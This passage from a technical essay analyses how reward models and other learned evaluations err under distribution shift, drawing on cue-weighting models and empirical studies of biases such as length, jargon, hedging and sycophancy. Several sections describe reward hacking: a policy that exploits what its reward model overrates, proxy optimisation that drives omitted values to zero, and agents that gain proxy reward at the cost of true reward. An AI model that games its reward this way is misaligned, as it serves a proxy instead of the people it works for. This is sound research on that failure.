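| 5, 3, 2, 1 | none | A | A | A |
| 20, 3, 2, 1 | correctness four times too heavy | A | A | A |
| 5, 3, 2, −1 | wrong sign for tone | A | A | A |
| 4, 3.5, 3, 2 | right order, but too even | A | A | B |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | equal weights | A | tie | B |
| 2, 3, 5, 1 | headings heavier than correctness | A | B | B |
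| −1, 3, 2, 1 | wrong sign for correctness | B | B | B |

An evaluation will choose A over draft 1 as long as it gives correctness a positive weight, even if its other weights are wrong. To choose A over draft 2, it must also give correctness more weight than headings, and to choose A over draft 3, more weight than headings and tone combined. The weight for completeness doesn't matter, because every answer is complete. The true weights are compensatory, since 5 is less than 3 + 2 + 1, but the first cue, correctness, still gives the right choice all three times.

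*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a case similar to the comparison with draft 3 to argue against equal weights. One answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France. The other is wrong but scores higher under equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In the paper's second case, three overlapping criteria all reward the same recommendation, so equal weights count it three times. An answer with that recommendation therefore beats a more informative one that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer opening hours.

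The loss from a wrong choice also depends on the rule. Baucells Alibés and colleagues scaled the weights to add up to 1 and assumed that an option cumulatively dominates on the first r of k cues but not beyond. They proved that a rule such as take-the-best, with its cues in the right order, then loses at most (k − r)/k. Against draft 3, A is ahead or level through three of the four cues, so choosing A could lose at most a quarter of the scale under any weights that keep the cues in that order. Tallying, which has no such bound, chooses draft 3 and would lose nearly the whole scale if correctness carried nearly all the weight.

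### What a high score says about the weights

Suppose a test consists of 90 pairs like the one with draft 1 and 10 like the one with draft 3. The evaluation with equal weights and the one that values headings above correctness both score 90%. They would disagree about many other answers, but accuracy doesn't reflect this because it counts only which option won. A high score may show only that most of the comparisons were easy.

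Real data sets have the same problem. Hogarth and Karelaia reanalyzed the 20 data sets from the 1999 contests, keeping at most five cues in each. On average, 67% of the pairs had either a dominant option or identical cue values, so the simple rules either all made the same choice or all had to guess. They then tested a deliberately naive rule that picks the dominant option if there is one and otherwise tosses a coin. It got 68% of new pairs right, only 3 or 4 percentage points behind take-the-best and tallying. Şimşek tested a similar rule based on cumulative dominance, and on numeric data it reached 91% of the linear rule's accuracy.

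The same calculation is possible for the chatbot data if we assume that the better answer is the one a positively weighted sum of the objectives would choose, whatever the weights are. A rule that doesn't use the weights, but follows the objectives when they agree and tosses a coin when they conflict, would then be right in about 91% of the HelpSteer pairs with five objectives and in only 73% of the BeaverTails pairs.

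Li and colleagues' training experiments support the same conclusion. They trained chatbots on two objectives at a time, with different weights on each, and varied the share of pairs in the data on which the objectives conflicted. With fewer conflicts, changing the weights generally made less difference to how the chatbots performed on the two objectives. This is expected because when both objectives favour the same answer, every positive weighting favours it too.

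There is also evidence that weights matter on some existing tests. Yang and colleagues had a language model judge which criterion was more important in every pair from a rubric, then turned the judgments into weights. On six benchmarks of paired answers, these weights consistently matched the preferred answers better than equal weights did. Both methods used the same criteria and the same checks on them, so the difference must come from pairs in which the criteria conflicted.

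Developers could therefore learn more about an evaluation's weights by reporting its accuracy on conflicting pairs separately. In the invented test, the evaluation that weights headings above correctness would score 100% on the 90 easy pairs and 0% on the ten conflicting pairs. Separate reporting would still miss some errors, such as the wrong sign for tone. The evaluation with that error gets all 100 pairs right and would fail only on a pair in which tone decides between the answers.

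## Which changes of environment should make an evaluation err in one direction?

A mistake in an evaluation can stay harmless until a change of environment makes it matter. The chatbot evaluation with the wrong sign for tone got all 100 test pairs right because tone never decided between two answers. The kind of change determines whether the resulting errors cancel out or all go in the same direction, and simple models can often predict which will happen.

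### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes two ways a robot's learned reward can fail in a new setting. In one, a person shows the robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, meaning that liquids should stay away from electronics, but the robot learns to avoid laptops. The direction of this error is predictable, because the robot will avoid laptops whatever it is carrying. In the other, the robot learns to pack art supplies from demonstrations with a paintbrush, then gives molding clay an arbitrary score. The score for an unfamiliar object like this could be too high or too low, so nobody could predict the direction of the error.

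The error of an evaluation is its score minus the true value. The same error on every option does not affect a comparison, because only differences count. Errors that are unrelated to any feature of the options can cause wrong choices, each of which loses some value, but over many choices these mistakes favour no particular kind of option. Systematic misalignment occurs when the error grows with some feature, so that the mistakes all favour options with more of that feature.

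An evaluation that errs in both directions can be as accurate as one that errs in only one. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a long answer and a short one, and the long one is better in half of them. One evaluation makes 50 mistakes in favour of long answers and 50 in favour of short ones, while another makes 100 mistakes that all favour long answers. Both are right 90% of the time, but the first selects 500 long answers and the second selects 600. Averaging the scores of several evaluations reduces errors that fall in both directions, provided they are independent, but it does not reduce an error that all the evaluations share.

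### An evaluation that sees one cue out of two

A small model shows how a change of environment can turn a good evaluation into a misleading one. Suppose the true value of an answer is

V = x₁ + 2x₂,

where x₁ is how detailed the answer is and x₂ is how accurate it is. Both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The evaluation sees only x₁ and uses it as the score. The weights and correlations here are invented, so the percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for any real system.

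Everything now depends on ρ, the correlation between detail and accuracy. The covariance of x₁ with V is 1 + 2ρ: 1 comes from detail itself and 2ρ from the accuracy that tends to accompany it. The variance of V is 1 + 4 + 4ρ. The correlation between the score and the true value is therefore

r = (1 + 2ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ).

Hogarth and Karelaia (2004), in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*, derived the probability that a single cue picks the better of two randomly drawn options. For normal variables, their double integral simplifies to

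accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

| Correlation of detail with accuracy (ρ) | Correlation of score with true value (r) | Pairs ranked correctly | Average change in V per extra point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 86% | +2.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 75% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 65% | +1.0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.45 | 35% | −0.6 |

If developers train and test the evaluation where ρ is 0.8, it looks good even though it ignores the more important cue. When detail and accuracy are unrelated, it still does better than chance. When ρ is below −0.5, it does worse than chance, because each extra point of detail adds less value than the accompanying loss of accuracy removes.

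After such a reversal, large differences in score are more misleading than small ones. Hogarth and Karelaia also give the probability of a correct choice for a particular gap between two options. When ρ is 0.8, an option that leads by two points is the better one in 99.9% of cases. When ρ is −0.8, it is the better one in only 24% of cases, while an option that leads by half a point is better in 43%.

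Hogarth and Karelaia assume a positive correlation and remark that multiplying one of the variables by −1 fixes a negative one. A researcher with data from the new environment can make this correction, but a deployed evaluation keeps the sign it learned.

The score can reverse only if the visible cue is negatively correlated with something that counts for more. If V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with positive weights, the score misleads on average only when the correlation ρ is below −w₁/w₂. No correlation is lower than −1, so this can't happen if the visible cue counts for at least as much as the omitted one. Negative correlations among many cues aren't enough by themselves either. If k cues have equal weights and every pair has the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than −1/(k − 1). At this limit, a single visible cue becomes useless but does not reverse.

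Even a milder shift can push choices in one direction if the evaluation has a second cue. A regression of V on x₁ in the training environment gives detail a weight of 2.6, of which 1.6 comes from its correlation with accuracy. If the evaluation also uses a visible cue x₃, such as clarity, which is unrelated to the others and has a true weight of 2, the learned score is 2.6x₁ + 2x₃. When detail and accuracy become unrelated, the correct weight for detail falls to 1, but the evaluation will still give up a point of clarity for a point of detail. Each such exchange favours detail and loses one point of true value on average.

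### Harder selection

The effect grows when a system chooses from many options. If it draws n answers independently and keeps the one with the highest x₁, the expected true value of that answer is (1 + 2ρ) times the expected maximum of x₁.

| Answers drawn | Expected highest x₁ | Expected V, ρ = 0.8 | Expected V, ρ = 0 | Expected V, ρ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
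| 16 | 1.77 | 4.6 | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

When ρ is 0, the omitted cue acts as noise that makes selection less efficient, but choosing from more answers still helps. When ρ is −0.8, a random answer is better on average than the highest-scoring of four, which is better on average than the highest-scoring of 100.

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves a more general rule. If selection multiplies the probability of each case by exp(λ × score), the average true value changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between true value and score. A larger λ means stronger selection. Gaikwad applies this rule to the situations a system ends up in, and the same proof works for options. In the two-cue model the covariance is 1 + 2ρ, which gives the 2.6, 1.0 and −0.6 in the first table.

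The covariance in this rule is taken over the cases the system now reaches, so it can change from positive to negative as selection gets stronger. A positive correlation in the training data therefore does not guarantee that more selection will keep helping.

### Seven changes and their predicted errors

The table applies this reasoning to seven changes of environment. Its predictions are inferences from the models in this section and the previous one, not measurements.

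| Change of environment | Example | Predicted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The mix of familiar cases changes | Users ask more legal questions and fewer cooking questions | Old errors become more or less common, but no new direction appears |
| 2. Cues that used to go together come apart | Detailed answers are no longer more accurate | Choices favour options that are strong on the visible cue |
| 3. A cue's relation to value reverses | Formal wording suits a contract but spoils a condolence letter | Accuracy falls below one half where that cue decides, and harder selection makes outcomes worse |
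| 4. Trade-offs replace dominance | Each remaining answer is best at something different | Choices favour whichever cue has too much weight |
| 5. Something valuable begins to vary | All training answers were safe, but some new ones are not | Errors have no clear direction at first, but go against the valuable thing if it competes with a rewarded cue |
| 6. The system selects options for their score | A chatbot learns to write what its reward model likes | Choices favour whatever the evaluation overrates, more strongly as selection hardens |
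| 7. The consequences of actions change | Building work blocks a robot's usual corridor | The system keeps choosing what used to pay |

A new mix of subjects is the mildest change, but it can still do harm. Suppose an evaluation is right in 95% of cooking pairs and 60% of legal pairs, and all its legal mistakes favour longer answers. If legal questions rise from a tenth of the total to half, overall accuracy falls from 91.5% to 77.5%, and the share of all choices that wrongly favour a longer legal answer rises from 4% to 20%. The evaluation's accuracy on each subject hasn't changed, so anyone with separate figures for the two subjects could have predicted the whole change.

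When cues that used to occur together no longer do, the evaluation may follow a feature that never had any value of its own. In a robotics experiment in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), reward models relied on the colour of a cube and became much less accurate when the colours changed. Losing such a cue moves accuracy towards one half, and accuracy would fall below that only if the colour were consistently associated with the wrong option.

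### How good options create trade-offs

Removing the bad options can by itself shift an environment from dominance to trade-offs, even if the users and tasks stay the same. An invented example has six answers and the same formula for true value, detail plus twice accuracy.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 13 |
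| E | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| F | 5 | 3 | 11 |

Across the six answers, detail and accuracy have a correlation of 0.6. An evaluation based only on detail ranks 14 of the 15 pairs and gets 11 of those right, a validity of 79%. If we remove A, B and C, which are each dominated by another answer, the correlation among D, E and F is −1 and the evaluation gets all three pairs wrong.

With two cues, this change of sign is unavoidable. If one of two undominated options is better on detail, it must be worse on accuracy, or it would dominate the other. Fasolo, McClelland and Todd (2005), in *Escaping the Tyranny of Choice*, likewise point out that shoppers face negatively related attributes once dominated products are gone. However, a conflict between cues doesn't by itself make the evaluation wrong. If detail counted double instead of accuracy, F would be the best answer and the evaluation would rank all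 three correctly.

The example also shows why accuracy over all pairs can overstate how well a system chooses. The evaluation picks F both from the full set of six and from the last three, so removing the weak answers did not make its choice worse. Whenever a system looks for a single best option, the serious candidates are undominated, and many of the pairs an evaluation gets right involve options that could not have been the best.

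Fasolo and colleagues measured how much worse choices become in each kind of environment when an evaluation leaves out attributes. They simulated choices among 21 products with six attributes and scored each choice on a scale from the worst product to the best. When the attributes were positively correlated, using a single attribute gave a choice within 10% of the best. When they were negatively correlated and equally important, reaching that level took five attributes. When they were negatively correlated but unequally important, the most important attribute was enough. The share of undominated products was 35% with positive correlations and 95% with negative ones. Real digital cameras from a shopping website gave results similar to those for the negatively correlated products.

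An evaluation that omits some cues should therefore cope with trade-offs if it includes the most important cue, but do badly on them if it includes only lesser ones. Simple dominance was very common in some of Şimşek's data sets and almost absent from others, so moving from one subject to another could change most choices from easy ones to ones that involve trade-offs.

### When something valuable begins to vary

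If every training answer is safe, comparing the answers gives no evidence about the value of safety. A simple weighted sum with a penalty on large weights would give safety a weight of zero. A network might respond arbitrarily to the first unsafe answers, as the robot did with the molding clay. Either way, the errors have no predictable direction as long as safety is unrelated to the cues the evaluation rewards.

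However, valuable things often compete for limited resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world in which people care about several attributes but give a machine a proxy that includes only some of them. They prove that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher proxy score.

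Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of all four, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Limited attention keeps the sum of the four attributes' squares at or below 100. Suppose, using invented numbers, that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at about 6.8 each, and none can fall below zero.

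| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true value rises and then falls below its starting level. Anyone who stopped measuring midway would conclude that the proxy was working.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss has no limit if, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a bounded set and the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The loss requires neither faulty data nor a mistake about the attributes the machine does measure. But they assume that resources are limited and that the machine optimises completely, so their model does not predict how much harm weaker or briefer optimisation would do.

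### When the system changes its own cases

Selecting for the score causes policy-induced shift, the only change on the list that using the evaluation is enough to cause. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this shift keeps growing as training moves the policy further from the one that supplied the reward model's training cases.

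Selecting the highest-scoring answer makes the evaluation err toward overrating, because selection favors the answers it overrates. Suppose 50% of the base policy's answers are good, 45% are bad and plain, and 5% are bad but contain a phrase that the evaluation scores above everything else. If the evaluation also scores good answers above plain bad ones, it is right in 90% of comparisons between a good answer and a bad one, which would look respectable in a test. Keeping the highest-scoring of four answers raises the share of good ones from 50% to 77%. With 16 answers the share falls to 44%, and with 64 it falls to 4%, because at least one of the 64 nearly always contains the phrase.

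*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by splitting the reward into a true part and a spurious part. Stronger optimisation amplifies the spurious part, and in a two-point example the true acceptance rate falls even though the reward seemed predictive in training. In experiments reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), agents gained proxy reward at the expense of true reward, although the two were positively correlated in three of four environments. The correlation was lower in the situations a trained agent reached than in those an earlier version of it reached. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) still proves a lower bound on true reward for proxies that correlate with it under the base policy.

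A change in consequences mainly affects value functions, because they summarise what used to follow from each state or action. Suppose a delivery robot values corridor A at 10 and corridor B at 8. If building work reduces A's true value to 4, the robot keeps using A and loses 4 points per trip until it updates its estimate. If instead B improves to 12, the robot also keeps using A and loses 2 points per trip. The second error may last longer, because the robot never enters B and gets no evidence that it has improved. In both cases, the robot errs towards its old choice. If many corridors change at random, some of the old favourites will have improved, which cancels part of the error.

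### What "covariate shift" and "concept shift" leave out

Machine-learning researchers usually classify distribution shifts by which probabilities change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct judgment for each input stays the same. In concept shift, the correct judgment for a given input changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also lists sub-population shift, the new mix in the table above, in which the same groups of cases appear in new proportions.

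Whether the two-cue model shows covariate or concept shift depends on which cues we observe. If we observe both detail and accuracy, V is still x₁ + 2x₂ and only the joint distribution of the cues has changed, which is covariate shift. But the evaluation uses only detail, and the expected value of an answer given its detail has changed from 2.6x₁ to −0.6x₁, which is concept shift. The distribution of x₁ has not changed, so monitoring only the evaluation's input would not reveal the shift. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), missing variables and hidden confounders make concept shift common in practice in tabular data.

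*OoD-Bench* (2021) divides distribution shifts in a different way that fits the list better. Diversity shift introduces kinds of cases that were absent from training, as when something valuable begins to vary. Correlation shift changes how often familiar features occur together, so it includes cues that stop occurring together or whose correlation reverses.

The usual definition of concept shift also fails when new cases fall outside the old range. It compares the correct judgments in training and deployment for the same input. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that this comparison has no definite value if training never contained that input. In the safety example, the training data don't determine how people would have judged an unsafe answer. Chen and Xia instead match training cases with similar deployment cases and compare the judgments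 within each match. This gives a definite number, but it requires judged examples from both environments.

That number is also an average distance, which is never negative, so it can show that judgments have moved but not which options the old evaluation now overrates. Bounds on a reward model's error have the same limitation. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives one from the model's error on its training distribution and how far the policy has moved from that distribution. An evaluation that overrates every detailed answer by one point has the same average squared error as one that is off by a point in random directions, but the two would lead a chatbot to behave quite differently.

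For systems that act over many steps, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by their source. The source can be the starting states, what the system observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, what follows from them, or how reward is assigned. In published benchmarks and the paper's own grid-world experiments, the ranking of learning methods varied with the source of the shift, and no method was best under all five. Passing a test with new starting states is therefore weak evidence that a value function will cope when actions have new consequences.

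An ordinary policy update does not necessarily count as a shift in any of this taxonomy's five sources, because the environment may not have changed. But the update alone can change which cues occur together among the options a learned evaluation has to judge.

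## What do reward models rely on, and how do they fare on unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers can test how a finished reward model handles the first five changes in the previous section's table by giving it new pairs of answers to score. The existing studies were not designed around these changes, so matching each study to a change is an inference. However, several of the studies isolate a single cue and record which way the model errs.

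### Formatting and jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, come closest to measuring cue validity in real training data. They examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many of the best open reward models. When only one of two answers had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one was heavy with jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These percentages are the cues' validities for predicting annotators' choices, and the figure for jargon is barely above chance.

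They then tested four reward models trained on this collection. Ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, so they had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, such as jargon, and change nothing else. The version without the feature was also a rewrite, so both answers carried the same traces of rewriting. They made such pairs for five features, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

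For formatting, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the judges on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon, and for vague answers that make many unspecific claims, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. The models favoured the answer with added jargon or vagueness much more often than people did. This is the error predicted in the previous section for a cue that no longer accompanies what it usually signals. Jargon in ordinary text probably tends to accompany expertise, and the rewriting separated the two.

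The test shows the direction of a cue's effect but not its size. If two answers differ in only one feature, any positive weight on that feature puts the answer that has it ahead. The formula from the first section would give list formatting a weight of ln(0.655 / 0.345), or 0.64, and jargon a weight of 0.18, but a model with either weight would choose the answer with the feature in 100% of such pairs.

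The main finding of Bharadwaj and colleagues is that the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison, averaged over the five features, was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. They suggest that reward models amplify faint patterns in the training data. Part of the gap may exist only because a model turns a tiny difference in score into a consistent choice, while people's choices vary, but that can't explain why the two averages have opposite signs.

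### Length has no single direction

Early studies found that reward models give long answers high scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews the evidence and adds that longer answers are over-represented among those annotators chose. Length also carries some real information. In one experiment the paper reviews, methods that weakened the link between length and score lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

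More recent models can err the other way. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Each problem had a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after. A model unaffected by length would rank both versions of the correct answer above the wrong one equally often.

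The oldest of the five reward models, built on the language model DeBERTa, performed at chance when the correct answer was short, but usually ranked a padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overshoot. Because some models erred toward longer answers and others toward shorter ones, an average over all five could make length look harmless.

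One of the overcorrected models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still tended to give higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers six kinds of task. The correlation between its scores and answer length was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. Either the longer answers in that benchmark are better, or the weight the model gives to length depends on the kind of question.

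The validity of length also varies within RewardBench 2. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose surface features, then tested statistically which ones predicted the benchmark's labels. In the Focus subset, length and heavy formatting mostly marked the rejected answers. In the Safety subset, apologetic refusals predicted the label without exception, and in the precise instruction-following subset, none of 95 candidate features passed this test. The paper did not test any reward model on these features, but a model that always rewarded length would be wrong more often than right on Focus pairs where length decided its choice, as the previous section predicted for a cue whose relation to value reverses.

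### Confident tone and agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of confidence by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When they hedged the correct answer, the five models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored an unhedged wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge, although the hedged version is more honest. These pairs resemble the change from dominance to trade-offs. When neither answer is hedged, no cue competes with correctness, but when only the correct answer is hedged, confidence favors the wrong one.

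To test agreement with the user, they selected the questions on which a model scored the correct option highest, then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a correct suggestion | Sides with the user if half of all suggestions are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 62% |
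| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% | 64% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% | 79% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% | 60% |

A model that ignored the suggestions would have 0%, 100% and 50% in these columns. All five models are above 50% in the last column, so their errors tend to favor the user's suggestion. The DeBERTa model also often errs the other way, rejecting 40% of correct suggestions on questions that it answered correctly without help.

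The same figures show that a new mix of familiar cases can lower accuracy. If users are right 90% of the time, AllenAI-Llama-8B can be right on at most 94% of these questions. If users are right only half the time, the limit falls to 71%, and nearly all the extra errors favour the user.

Some of this leaning comes from the preference labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that human annotators reward flattering agreement, and the Skywork-trained models in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues favoured agreeable answers no more often than people did. Labels from an AI system can show the same pattern. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of rubric criteria, so its weights can be read directly. A language model supplied the preferences, guided by the Claude constitution, a set of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy,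 but the fitted weight on sycophancy was still positive.

### How reliable must an irrelevant cue be?

None of these studies varied a cue's validity in training to see when a model starts to use it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Spurious Tool Use* with agents, which are language models that can call tools during a task. They did not train a reward model, so their results apply to reward models only by analogy.

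They built a training set of 500 factual questions, which a web search helps to answer, and 500 maths problems, for which a Python interpreter is more useful. They added an irrelevant cue to all the questions of one kind. Three cues suggested searching: a label naming a web index as the source, a "reference" tag, and an instruction, common in systems that retrieve documents, to put the final answer between special tags. Three others, such as the header of a code notebook, suggested programming. In a separate run for each cue, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The reward did not penalise needless searches, so it gave the agent no reason to avoid them.

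They tested the agent on the same maths problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched the web. After training with the answer-tag instruction on factual questions, the agent searched on 23.4% of problems from DeepMath, a harder maths collection, with the instruction and 1.7% without it. For an agent trained without any cue, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. The web-index label had the largest effect, raising searches on GSM8K from 0.9% to 40.1%. All the errors were towards the tool that had accompanied the cue in training.

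The programming cues had almost no effect when they accompanied maths problems in training. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the agent having learned no useful habit on maths for the cues to trigger, since its accuracy there stayed flat during training while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. When they swapped the cues, so that programming cues accompanied factual questions, needless searching rose by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search. A cue therefore seems to have much effect only when the agent has learned a behaviour well and the cue's meaning fits that behaviour.

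Finally, they varied how well the answer-tag instruction matched the task. The first column below gives the share of training questions with the instruction that came from the search task, and the other columns give the rise in needless searches in percentage points.

| Match in training | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
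| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect is clear at 80% and above and largely gone at 70% and below. Each row comes from a single 30-step training run with one cue, so the threshold's position is uncertain. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold holds for other cues or longer training.

The match in this table is the share of questions with the cue for which the inference "this cue means search" would be correct. It is close to cue validity, but cue validity is calculated over pairs rather than single questions. If we treat the match as a validity anyway, the one-cue formula gives a weight of 1.39 at 80% and 0.85 at 70%. The formula therefore predicts a gradual decline, by about two fifths over this range, but the decline in the experiment was sudden. The formula also assumes that no other cue is available. Here the text of the question already revealed whether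 a search would help, so a fully trained agent would have gained little from a cue that was right 80% of the time.

A threshold near 80% doesn't seem to carry over to reward models. List formatting and jargon had validities of 65.5% and 54.4% in the Skywork data, yet both affected the models' choices. This may be because the two kinds of test differ in sensitivity. Comparing scores detects any weight above zero, whereas an agent's behaviour changes noticeably only if the cue makes a search much more likely.

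### Explicit and implicit reward models

The design of a reward model also affects which cues it uses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs that can share the same starting language model, training comparisons and Bradley-Terry formula. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer, a list of numbers that largely reflects their meaning. An implicit reward model uses the probability that the language model gives to the answer's exact words:

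score = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training),

where β is a fixed positive constant.

In a small controlled test by Razin and colleagues, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers substituted new wordings such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. A model that couldn't tell agreement from disagreement would have scored about 50%, so the implicit models still distinguished the two but reversed their ranking.

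The explanation lies in what a training step does to answers that are not in the training data. For an explicit model with fixed internal representations, a step changes the score of a new answer in proportion to

h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected)),

where h is the representation and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. "Certainly" has a representation close to that of "yes", so its score rises too. An implicit model raises the score of "yes" by making the word more probable. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so the increase comes at the expense of the alternatives, and "certainly" is a likely alternative to "yes" in the same place. Razin and colleagues derived these effects for fixed representations, but they let the representations change in their experiments and still found the reversal.

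They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The models had to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Implicit models did so in 99.3% of new test pairs and explicit models in 98.0%, even though the implicit models could not produce a single correct cycle.

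The larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both designs on either 2,000 comparisons of general chat answers or 1,000 comparisons of maths solutions, then tested them on sets of 200 pairs. For some tests, a language model had reworded or translated the chat answers. The table gives the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Test pairs | Trained on chat, explicit | Trained on chat, implicit | Trained on maths, explicit | Trained on maths, implicit |
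|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Chat, reworded | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| Maths, same source as the training set | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths, another source | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Computer code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit reward models cope less well than explicit ones with new wording, and their maths-trained models support this better than their chat-trained ones. On maths problems from another source, explicit models were right in 98.8% of pairs and implicit models in 51.5%. Among the chat-trained models, implicit models were less accurate after every change of wording or language, but they were already 10.6 points behind on ordinary chat pairs. Rewording lowered accuracy by about the same amount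 for both designs, 6.5 points for explicit models and 6.7 for implicit ones. Translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points for explicit models and only 3.0 for implicit ones. Razin and colleagues attribute the initial gap to wording as well, since new test answers resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words.

Implicit reward models can outperform explicit ones when the subject changes. After training on chat, they did better on code and on one of the two maths tests, and equally well on the other. Razin and colleagues don't explain this, but suggest that other factors are involved.

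The results of other evaluator comparisons also depend on the language and the subject. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, compared large general-purpose models with CometKiwi, a three-year-old specialist model for judging translations that has only 550 million parameters. On hard pairs of English-to-Chinese translations, CometKiwi picked the better one 86% of the time and GPT-4o 80%. On Chinese-to-English translations, CometKiwi was right 59% of the time and GPT-4o 77%. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many reward models for step-by-step reasoning do worse when the subject, the difficulty or the format of the reasoning changes.

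### What average accuracy hides

Most of these results on wording, language and subject are averages, which don't show whether the models err consistently toward one kind of answer, such as longer ones. Razin and colleagues give no separate figures for pairs in which the better answer is longer, for example, so the losses from rewording and translation could reflect either scattered errors or a consistent bias.

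Accuracy well below 50% is more informative, because errors unrelated to the answers' quality can only pull accuracy towards 50%. The controlled test of implicit models is the clearest example. *reWordBench* (2025) changed the inputs of leading reward models in ways that should not affect which answer is better, and for some changes accuracy fell significantly below chance. In those cases, something in the altered text must have led the models to favour the worse answer. The maths-trained models in the table also scored below 50% on all the chat tests, but on a set of 200 pairs the standard error is up to 3.5 points, so even the lowest figure, 43.3%, is slightly less than two standard errors below chance.

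*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) repeatedly reworded the parts of each answer that most affected the score until the model's ranking flipped. Because this was a deliberate search for failures, it shows that rewording can flip a ranking, but not how often ordinary rewording does so.

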